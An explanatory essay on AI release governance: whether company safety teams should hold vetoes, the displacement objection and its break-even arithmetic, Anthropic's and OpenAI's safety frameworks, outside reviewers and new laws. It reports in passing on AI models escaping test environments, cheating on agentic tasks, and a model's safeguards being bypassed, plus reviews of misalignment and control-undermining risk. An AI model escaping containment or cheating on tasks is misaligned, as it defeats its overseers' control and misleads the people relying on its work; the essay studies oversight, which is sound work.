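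The promise always had exceptions. Under the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any rival that had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and relax them if its rivals did less, but since the 2026 change it starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if its rivals do more or if it has a clear lead.

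A company with a clear lead loses little by holding back. Anthropic says that if it has a model that could replace its whole research staff, or one that would roughly double the pace of AI progress, and no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That commitment lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

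Anthropic also requires extra approval when it relies on the displacement argument. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve its risk reports. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the claim that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other developers' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report too. This requirement is in some tension with the view that competition is a reason to let fewer people block a release.

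### What critics of the change say

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), was glad that Anthropic had announced the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word. But he thought Anthropic had broken promises that people had relied on, which would make it harder for companies and governments to trust one another in future. He quoted Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

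Mowshowitz also objects to the reasoning. The old exception applied only if a rival had crossed a threshold or was about to, but Anthropic is now willing to cross it first. He fears that pointing to worse companies will become an excuse to go ahead "essentially no matter how risky it is", and that Anthropic's example will make other companies less willing to make sacrifices of their own. Williams and Freund partly share the second worry, because many companies modelled their safety frameworks on Anthropic's.

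If they are right, the displacement argument partly creates the conditions it describes. When a company says it cannot risk being more careful than its rivals, it gives them a reason to be less careful, which then strengthens the company's own case for releasing its model.

Williams and Freund nevertheless came to prefer the new policy to the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept its promise by pausing, and fallen behind. It could instead have relied on the exception, but that would have given it a reason to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Williams and Freund thought it better to admit the constraint. They objected, however, that a company that blames a collective action problem ought to campaign harder for regulation than Anthropic had.

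### OpenAI's marginal-risk clause

OpenAI had adopted a version of the argument ten months earlier. Its 2025 Preparedness Framework considers what would happen if another developer released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. The risk in the world would go up, and OpenAI's own safeguards could do less to bring it down. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires in that area of capability, under three conditions:

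- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

These are sensible limits, and the duty to tell the public is the most useful because it lets outsiders dispute the comparison. But competitors can influence a release even if OpenAI never uses the clause. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group must consider the baseline risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, and none of the three conditions applies to that judgement.

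### OpenAI's proposal for shared standards

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed rules for the whole industry. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.

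OpenAI argues that careful companies will fall behind without shared rules. It says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". Constantin points out that the proposal for shared rules does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

Agreement among leading developers will not be easy. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that at a staff meeting in September, Altman had already raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival companies. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* expects OpenAI to get a "reality check" on how hard it is to get every leading developer to join.

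If common standards worked, they would remove most of the displacement problem, because users who left one company would move to another that followed the same rules. But they are not an argument against a veto, since a company can campaign for common standards and still let its safety team stop a dangerous release before they exist.

### The break-even point

Suppose a veto withholds one unit of use of a model, say a million conversations. Let *r*-own be the harm one would expect from that use, and *r*-rival the harm from the same amount of use of a competitor's model. If a share *s* of the use moves to the competitor, the veto removes *r*-own and adds *s* × *r*-rival. It therefore raises total harm only if

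*s* > *r*-own / *r*-rival.

If the competitor's model is twice as risky, more than half the use has to move before the veto does more harm than good.

| Risk of the competitor's model, compared with the withheld one | Share of use that must move before the veto raises total harm |
|---|---|
| Half as risky | Cannot happen, even if all of it moves |
| Equally risky | Cannot happen; if all of it moves, harm stays the same |
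| Twice as risky | More than 50% |
| Four times as risky | More than 25% |
| Ten times as risky | More than 10% |

So the objection requires more than a less careful competitor. It also can't be right for every company at once. If company A's model is riskier than company B's, A cannot justify a release by saying that its users would otherwise go to B. The argument is never valid for the company with the riskiest model, although that company has as much commercial reason to make it as any other.

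The same arithmetic applies to a race to develop powerful AI. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley supposes that things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic develops the technology quickly and a 60% chance if someone else does. Disaster is then twice as likely with the rival (40% rather than 20%), so stopping alone raises the overall risk if someone else is more than 50% likely to go ahead anyway. With several companies only months apart, that seems likely. But this argument is about giving up development, and a company whose safety team blocks a launch can go on developing while its customers may wait for the release.

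### How risky are the competitors?

The security startup Gray Swan runs the same safety tests on many companies' models, which gives a rough idea of the ratio. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures among other things how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against helping with chemical weapons. The rate was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If those rates reflected all of the risk, withholding Astra would do more harm than good once more than about 25% of its use moved to Neon.

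The tracker also records how often models cheat on ordinary agentic tasks. Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Neon in 8.0%, which lowers the break-even share to 10%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest cheating rates. Open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but two closed models, Grok 4.7 (50.9% of runs) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%), cheated even more often. If 2% of Astra's users moved to Grok, that would more than cancel the benefit of withholding Astra.

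A July 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute found much smaller differences. It measured how often five OpenAI and Anthropic models cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and the rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). Even if all of Mythos Preview's displaced users had switched to GPT-5.4, withholding Mythos Preview would have increased cheating only if more than 55% of its use had moved. But the institute tested models from only two companies, the two that did best in Gray Swan's tracker.

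Gray Swan's figures, which suggest that some rivals are many times riskier, support the critics less than they seem to, because they describe models that companies have already released. A safety team would use a veto on a model that had done badly. If 10% of attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded on OpenAI's next model, that model would be riskier on this measure than Gemini 4 Neon, and blocking it would reduce harm even if every user went to Google.

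The tests also measure how well safeguards hold, not what a person could do once they fail. Suppose the withheld model's safeguards fail 2% of the time and an attacker who gets past them succeeds half the time, so the risk per attempt is 1%. A rival's safeguards fail 20% of the time, but its model is weaker and an attacker who gets past them succeeds only once in 50 tries, so the risk is 0.4%. Moving attempts to the rival lowers the risk, so displacement cannot make this veto harmful. If the rival's model later becomes just as capable, its risk rises to 10% per attempt, and the veto would raise total harm if more than a tenth of attempts moved to it.

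The objection is weakest when a company is the first to develop a dangerous ability, which is also when a safety team is most likely to want to block a release. It gets stronger as competitors catch up. Competitors are often only months behind, so a decision to block a release that was right in March could be wrong by September.

### Attackers and ordinary customers

The share *s* also depends on the type of harm. If a law firm moves its contract reviews to another company's model, the risk of a biological attack hardly changes, because the risk of deliberate misuse depends on how many would-be attackers move. The number of ordinary customers who move matters for harm caused by agents that cheat or make mistakes.

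Attackers seem to find substitutes easily, at least for routine crime. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models, or buying access to commercial models from illicit resellers, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The centre found that the attacks were faster and more persistent than before, but not of a new kind.

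Withholding one more commercial model would probably have little effect on crimes like these, because the attackers already have what they need. The report is not evidence that a cheap open model could replace a much more capable one that a safety team had blocked. The market in resold access suggests that some attackers think commercial models are worth extra trouble and expense.

### When the delay is short

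If a release were blocked, many customers would keep using the company's previous model. Suppose 80% do so, and that model is half as risky as the new one, while the other 20% move to a rival that is twice as risky as the new one. Total harm is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8 of what the release would have caused, so the veto still reduces harm by a fifth.

A short hold should move less use than a long one, because few companies will rewrite their software to avoid waiting three weeks. But those that do may not come back. Suppose a safety team holds a model for a month, and 2% of its use moves to a rival at once and stays there for the following year. If the wait does nothing to improve the model, the hold raises total harm over the 13 months once the rival is about 5 times as risky. If the company uses the month to halve the model's risk, the rival would have to be about 27 times as risky,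 because the repair protects the other 98% of the use for a whole year. (Both figures ignore any harm from the older model during the wait.)

The objection that releases move to less careful competitors depends a good deal on whether a veto leads the company to fix the model. If the safety team blocks a release and the model stays the same, the company loses customers in return for a month's protection.

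### Falling behind

Anthropic mainly fears that a company that stops will lose its influence along with its customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls the way he hopes to use that influence the "Race to the Top". Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, recruits who choose Anthropic because of it tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. Amodei thinks this works best for the leading company, but he concedes that it still works to some extent for others and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

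In the formula, a careful leader lowers *r*-rival. If a veto made that company lose its lead, *r*-rival might rise again for every company's users. One blocked release seems unlikely to have that effect, but several in a row might.

Anthropic's own history suggests, however, that a company does not need to lead the market to influence its competitors. OpenAI had far more users than Anthropic when Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, yet OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. A costly pause could also increase a company's influence. Williams and Freund think that pausing under the old policy would have credibly signaled that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have prompted others to act.

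The fear of losing the ability to do safety research applies mainly to a pause in development. After a release veto, the company still has the model, and its researchers can study it and use it to build better safeguards or the next model. But the company loses revenue, which pays for the research, and some of what it would have learned from watching customers use the model.

Internal use also reduces the benefit of a veto, because the model can still do harm inside the company or escape from it, as OpenAI's did before the break-in at Hugging Face. The *r*-own in the formula should therefore include only the harm from customers' use. If half of a model's danger comes from internal use, a release veto removes only the other half, and the break-even share of displaced use is also halved.

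### The pauses of 2026

Both companies have recently held back on their own, despite arguing against doing so. OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped from its isolated test environment (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*), and paused again in September. By mid-November, however, Gray Swan's tracker listed a new OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says the delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident prompted it. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

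The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the delay will have little effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a median estimate of 2 to 3 days, which he considers slightly too low. The estimate is small because Anthropic's other research and development continues.

Lifland expects a larger effect from another of Anthropic's experiments, a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to speed up AI research. He estimates that keeping this up throughout a period of rapid automation would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These estimates come from a speculative model with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that a company loses ground mainly when it can't use a new model in its own research, and a release veto doesn't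 stop it from using one there.

The delay also bears on Mowshowitz's criticism, because in the spring he promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important sacrifice. Six weeks without pretraining is the nearest it has come. But a sceptical commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of training and would have spent the time on other work anyway, which outsiders cannot easily check. These episodes also don't measure how many customers leave, because the companies' existing models stayed on sale in each case.

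### How much use would move

Nobody appears to have published figures on how many customers switch when an AI company withholds a model. OpenAI does not seem to have released data on where users went after it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan because it was short of computing power, as Siddiqui reports. If rivals' sign-ups had jumped that week, the increase would have given a rough estimate of *s* for new customers. It would not have measured how many people leave a product they already use, because existing subscribers kept their access.

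Other industries have better data. In 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company owned by the US government, shut down its Browns Ferry and Sequoyah nuclear plants over safety concerns. Edson Severnini found that coal plants replaced the lost electricity almost one for one (*Impacts of Nuclear Plant Shutdown on Coal-Fired Power Generation and Infant Health in the Tennessee Valley in the 1980s*, 2017). Air pollution rose around the plants that burned the extra coal, and average birth weight fell by more than 100 grams in the most affected places.

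In this case *s* was close to 1, and the substitute did measurable harm. That does not settle whether the shutdown was a mistake, because Severnini measured the pollution but not the nuclear accidents that the shutdown may have prevented. But the regulators and engineers who worried about reactors were not responsible for the health of babies born near coal plants, and a safety team that looks only at the danger from its own company's release could also overlook the harm done by a substitute.

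Electricity is an extreme case of substitution because customers cannot tell which plant their power comes from, they need it at once, and the authority already owned coal plants with spare capacity. People who wanted a withheld AI model would notice the difference if they had to use another, and some would do without. The Tennessee example also involved no rival, since the authority itself supplied the dirtier power, much as an AI company whose new model is blocked goes on selling its old one.

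Research on carbon leakage is a closer analogy to competition between companies. When one country makes its industry pay for carbon emissions, some production may move to countries that don't. Economists calculate the leakage rate by dividing the increase in emissions abroad by the reduction at home. In the terms used here, that rate is *s* × *r*-rival / *r*-own, so a policy backfires if it exceeds 100%.

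Most estimates are far below that. *Would Border Carbon Adjustments Prevent Carbon Leakage and Heavy Industry Competitiveness Losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2014) pooled 25 studies based on economic models. Without border measures to protect domestic industry, leakage was typically between 5% and 25%, averaging 14%. If foreign factories emitted twice as much per tonne of goods, 14% leakage would mean that only 7% of production had moved.

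Data on what companies did support the same conclusion. *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?* (Naegele and Zaklan, 2019) found no evidence that the European Union's carbon market had pushed manufacturing emissions abroad, though carbon was cheap in the years studied and many factories received free permits. Leakage above 100% is possible in theory, and *Climate Change Policy, Market Structure, and Carbon Leakage* (Babiker, 2005) found rates of up to 130% in a model where heavy industry could relocate freely.

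These figures probably understate what would happen in AI, because a veto keeps a product off the market, whereas a carbon price only makes steel somewhat more expensive. A software company can also sometimes switch to another AI model in an afternoon, whereas moving a steelworks takes years. However, the AI company's existing models stay on sale when a release is blocked, so most customers would keep their current service and miss only an improvement.

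A reasonable guess is that *s* would be larger than in the carbon studies and well below the figure for Tennessee. If a veto moved 10% of use to a rival, the rival's model would have to be more than 10 times as risky for the veto to backfire. If it moved 30%, the rival's model would have to be more than about 3 times as risky. Gray Swan found gaps of that size between released models, so the objection cannot be dismissed when applied to a long block on a model whose dangerous abilities competitors already offer with weaker safeguards. It is much weaker against a block of a few weeks, or against blocking a model with a dangerous ability that no competitor's model has.

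## The alternative of advisory safety teams and outside regulation

A safety team can bind only its own company, but a law can also bind competitors. Many critics of a release veto would therefore have the law set a minimum standard for every developer. Within each company, safety staff would test models, give written advice and take serious disagreements to the board, and one accountable executive would decide whether to release them.

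If an advisory safety team found a dangerous flaw a few days before a launch, it would recommend a delay. The chief executive could still launch, but would have to sign a written explanation that the directors could read. If the launch broke the law, a regulator could punish the company or, under the strictest proposals, stop the launch.

### Advice that has to persuade

A safety team with a veto can block a model because its members have a bad feeling about it. Advisers have to convince someone who would rather launch, and that usually takes evidence, such as transcripts in which the model gave real help with a weapon. Critics of the veto therefore expect advisers to run better tests and raise fewer false alarms.

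*Opinions as Incentives*, by the economists Che and Kartik (2009), gives this argument some support. In their model, an adviser and a decision-maker want the same thing but start with different beliefs. The adviser expects good evidence to change the decision-maker's mind, and so works harder to find it, but also has more reason to keep quiet about evidence that points the other way. Che and Kartik conclude that a decision-maker should still choose an adviser who disagrees somewhat. An AI company could apply this by hiring safety staff who worry more than the chief executive does and requiring them to report all their test results, including the reassuring ones.

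An advisory team has to persuade others, so its good hunches also get rejected when it can't support them with evidence. The testers who thought OpenAI's flattering update of April 2025 felt slightly off were right, but they had no measurements to prove it.

### Formal and real authority

Advisers can have more power than their formal role gives them. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, by the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), distinguishes the right to make a decision (formal authority) from effective control over it (real authority). A superior who knows little about the options will often accept the proposal of a subordinate who has studied them, if their interests are close enough. The subordinate has more real authority when the superior is overloaded or the decision is urgent, and both conditions are common before an AI launch. A chief executive who can't read thousands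 of test results may do what the safety team recommends. But the product team also knows a lot about the model, and its interests may be closer to the chief executive's.

The theory gives less support to the idea that advisers work harder. Suppose the chief executive looks into a release personally and reaches a firm view with probability *E*. The safety team's findings matter only the rest of the time. If the team gains *b* from getting the decision it wants, its reward for finding out the facts is (1 − *E*)*b*. With formal authority, its reward would be (1 − *βE*)*b*, where *β* is the share of *b* that the team gets on average when the chief executive's preferred option goes ahead. If *E* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.5, an adviser's reward is 0.4*b* and a decider's is 0.7*b*. (A veto is only part of formal authority, because its holder can refuse a launch but not order one, so the real difference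 would probably be smaller.)

The two papers reach different conclusions because they rest on different assumptions about the person in charge. In Che and Kartik's model, good evidence changes that person's mind, whereas in Aghion and Tirole's, a person in charge who has already learned enough to choose does so regardless of what the subordinate has found.

### What people tell someone who can stop their work

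Engineers on the product team are often the first to know where a model is weak. Mentioning a doubt to a safety team that can only advise means an awkward meeting, but mentioning it to one that can block the release could mean a two-month delay. The threat of a veto therefore gives the product team a reason to fix faults early, but also a reason to say nothing about a fault it notices a week before the launch.

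Aghion and Tirole show that how much people communicate depends on who has formal authority. A safety team that hears only what the product team chooses to share may have very little real authority, even with a veto. The company could reduce this problem by giving safety staff direct access to the model, test results and internal messages, and by punishing concealment.

People also try to avoid reviewers who have no veto, and those reviewers can't give advice on a model they never hear about. Altman tried to avoid such reviewers, if Murati's testimony is accurate.

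### Who gets the job

A forum commenter replying to Akash's 2023 proposal pointed out that a company will pick a different kind of person for a job with a veto. The choice is therefore between one person with a veto and a different person without one. If the person without a veto understands the risks better, or is more independent or more cautious, the company may be safer with that person noticing problems and having to argue about them than with a veto holder who misses them.

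Suppose an adviser would spot 80% of serious problems, while the veto holder that management would choose would spot 50%. If executives heed three in four of the adviser's warnings, the adviser stops 60% of the dangerous releases and the veto holder stops 50%. If executives heed only one in four, the adviser stops 20%, and the veto is much better even though its holder spots fewer problems.

The selection argument is a good reason not to let the chief executive choose the veto holder, but a weaker reason to have no veto, since the board or an outside body could choose instead. Advisory teams may lose capable people who expect management to overrule them. Leike's resignation from OpenAI may be an example.

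### One person to hold responsible

When a release needs approval from both the chief executive and the safety team, each can shift responsibility to the other. The chief executive can say that the safety team cleared the model, and the team can say that it judged only the risks in its remit. If the safety team only advises, the chief executive makes the decision alone, and the team's objection is on record.

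This alternative works only if outsiders know who made the release decision and someone can penalise that person. Since 2016, British banks have had to name the senior managers responsible for their main activities. Regulators can fine or ban a manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. OpenAI's arrangements are much looser, and outsiders do not know who judged Astra's safeguards sufficient.

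Staff who think an executive has made a dangerous decision can report it. In April 2024 OpenAI introduced an anonymous hotline for concerns, and its policy recognises employees' right to report to government agencies, including the California attorney general's office. But the policy distinguishes between raising a concern and revealing trade secrets, and an engineer might find it hard to tell the two apart.

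### Internal audit

Jonas Schuett's *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024) proposes that these developers adopt internal audit, a check that banks and other large companies already use. Internal auditors are employees, but they report directly to the board and are independent of senior management. In the Three Lines Model, which is common, the first line is the staff who build and run the product and manage its risks day to day. The second line is specialists who advise and challenge them, and would normally include an AI company's safety team. The third line is the internal auditors, who check whether the other two are doing their jobs.

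The auditors might find that the company skipped a test its policy required, or that three executives in a row had overruled the safety team without recording why. They would not judge whether a particular model is safe. Schuett argues that the audits would give directors a more accurate picture of the risk, and that the auditors could be a contact point for whistleblowers. At OpenAI, where the Safety Advisory Group has no right of appeal, an audit function would add a channel to the board that the chief executive does not control.

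Schuett concedes that internal audit adds friction, that management can capture it, and that it depends on auditors who can recognise bad practice. It is also slow, and an audit that takes three months will not stop a launch due within days, though it can improve later ones.

### What the law requires in December 2026

To keep releases from moving to less careful competitors, critics of the veto propose a law that makes every company wait. This works only if the law requires roughly the same of every company, and most of the laws passed so far do not.

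| Law | Main duties for large developers | Can anyone block a release? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | No, but the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | No, but fines reach $1 million for a first violation |
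| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 | Apparently not |
| The EU's AI Act, with enforcement powers since August 2026 | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep models secure | Nobody has to approve a release, but the European Commission can seek to have a model restricted or withdrawn |

The New York law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and California uses the same threshold for its heaviest duties. The law firm Morrison Foerster says the Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). An annual audit will often cover models that have already been on sale for months.

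California's law requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. If a developer wrote a release veto into its framework, an executive who ignored the veto would expose the company to a penalty. But the company could still remove the veto, as long as it published the new framework and its reasons within 30 days.

The company also chooses which document counts under the Californian law. OpenAI complies through its Frontier Governance Framework, so a veto written only into its Preparedness Framework might not have this protection. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, complained that this framework is weaker than Anthropic's main policy and sets no binding rules for internal use, while Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility.

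Since each developer writes its own framework, two companies can obey the same law while holding themselves to very different standards. The stricter company runs the greater legal risk because it has made more promises it could break, which gives every company a reason to keep its framework vague.

Lawmakers have considered stronger rules. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have banned a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped the ban. California's SB 1047 contained a similar ban, but the governor vetoed the bill in 2024. Under both bills, the developer would have judged the risk first and faced a lawsuit if it was wrong.

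The European Commission can ask a company to reduce a model's systemic risk, restrict the model or withdraw it if the Commission has serious and substantiated concerns about that risk. It can fine a company that refuses. But it can normally act only after a model goes on the market. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary way of showing compliance with the AI Act, commits companies that sign it to go ahead with a model only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable. The code lists internal audit as one way of checking that their procedures work.

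EU rules have also widened the range of risks OpenAI assesses. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but the framework it wrote to comply with EU rules lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks. That framework also commits OpenAI to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what could make that justification fail. The effect of adding manipulation may be modest, since OpenAI calls its approach to it exploratory and thinks monitoring after release will often work better than testing before it.

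### Outside reviewers by invitation

The federal government has relied on promises from AI companies. In September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a White House accord that President Trump called "morally binding" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). By the end of December each company is supposed to form a team to monitor model safety and hire an outside auditor. By the end of January they should have minimum standards for their safety controls, and they aim to have independent board committees review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

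Some outside review has already produced useful criticism. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its misaligned models was low in July. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, and did neither.

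METR disagreed with Anthropic more directly about AI systems that automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly four months later. A safety team with a veto could have raised the same disagreement before a launch and insisted on an answer.

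The terms of such reviews have varied a lot within a few months. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the company's communications and legal team had to approve the write-up. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors, and no longer had a veto over publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). It could still redact confidential material. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Readers could see METR's conclusions about risk but could not check much of the reasoning.

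Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges says that METR has too few staff, that its people have social ties to AI companies that would disqualify a financial auditor, and that it has no authority over Anthropic that the company could not revoke. The last point is plainly right, and METR itself discloses the social ties. But METR's willingness to publish unwelcome findings suggests that its reviews are more than a formality.

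### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI announced in November 2026 that staff from four outside organisations would work inside the company. Apollo Research will examine whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study how models work internally, and Transluce will review the company's alignment tests.

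Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of one outside assessment. Transluce's staff have six weeks, starting in early December, and OpenAI approves who they are and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI may ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But the safety committee of OpenAI's board will receive the full, unredacted findings. This resembles the reporting line Schuett wants for internal auditors, and the committee's version may influence a release more than the public one.

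Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilot and thought OpenAI's partners were credible, but concluded that it did not meet Altman's September promise of access much like an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the organisations seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen these relationships (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

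OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This delay is sensible for a security hole that criminals could exploit. But if the problem raises doubt about whether to release a model at all, the public might not hear about it until after the launch.

### A proposal for mandatory vetting

*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), from the think tank Third Way, proposes that every developer of frontier models be required to submit them for outside vetting and be barred from releasing any that fail. Developers now choose whether to submit models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body with a budget of $15 million. Sexton wants Congress to give it at least $100 million a year.

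CAISI could do the vetting itself, or the government could license private auditors. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, takes the second approach. If an auditor finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the auditor must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary can suspend or restrict the model, even during development. Sexton objects that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide, before a model is released, whether to block the release.

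Sexton acknowledges that both approaches have drawbacks. Government agencies can take years to make decisions, while AI companies release models every few months, and a White House that controls releases could misuse that power. Private auditors might go easy on the companies that pay them. But Sexton points out that the government already intervenes without a proper process. In June 2026, it used an export control directive to suspend access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide after another company found a way around the model's safeguards. It later lifted the restrictions without explaining why.

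Sexton's proposal would give the binding veto to someone outside the company. The chief executive couldn't dismiss or replace that person, and the veto would cover competitors too. But a public official, like a safety team, can block too many releases for fear of blame or hold a narrow view of risk. Critics who oppose a safety team's veto on those grounds therefore need to explain why they would trust a regulator with one, or accept outside regulation that can't stop a release either.

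### While the outside half is mostly disclosure

Supporters of a veto have a strong objection that the outside regulation this alternative relies on is incomplete. The law is supposed to protect the public when a company rejects its safety team's advice, but in the United States it mostly requires companies to publish their policies, follow them and report accidents. If a chief executive rejects the team's advice and launches the next day, a regulator may learn about the dispute only after harm has occurred, or never.

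AI companies also help decide how strong outside regulation becomes. A draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with Congress, and that leaked in 2026, would have overridden significant parts of state law. Calvin objected that it set an enormously high bar for the government to block a model. Mowshowitz thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the bill better, and said the company had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one California eventually passed.

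Critics can answer that the gap is a reason to pass better laws, since a voluntary veto would bind only the companies willing to adopt one, which are probably not the most reckless. That is true, but a board could create a veto at its next meeting, while a federal licensing system might take years. Until then, the danger from the gap depends largely on how often executives follow advice they are free to ignore.

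## Whether safety advice is followed when it does not bind

Banks, drug companies and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) take advice on risk that they are free to reject. Researchers and official inquiries have checked what happened after some of this advice was given, which outsiders can rarely do for AI releases.

### Risk officers at banks

A large bank's chief risk officer estimates how much the bank could lose on its loans and trades, and warns the chief executive when the figure looks too high. Some banks take the officer more seriously than others. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Ellul and Yerramilli scored about 70 large American banks on the strength and independence of their risk management. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was an executive, was among its five best-paid people and earned a large fraction of the chief executive's pay. It also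 scored higher if the board's risk committee met often and included an independent director with banking experience.

Banks with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans, better profits and better share returns during it. They also had lower tail risk, meaning their shares fell less, on average, on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Between 1995 and 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk in the next.

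The score measures the risk officer's standing, partly by pay. It does not record how often the officer objected or how often executives gave way, and it does not distinguish officers who could block a trade from those who could only object to it.

It is also unclear whether the risk officers made the banks safer. A cautious board may both hire a powerful risk officer and choose safer loans, so the officer gets credit for the board's caution. Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this by comparing each bank with itself in other years, which removes the effect of fixed differences between banks. But a new chief executive who wanted less risk might promote the risk officer and cut lending in the same year. The bias could also make risk officers look less effective than they are, since a bank that plans to take bigger risks has more need of a strong risk department.

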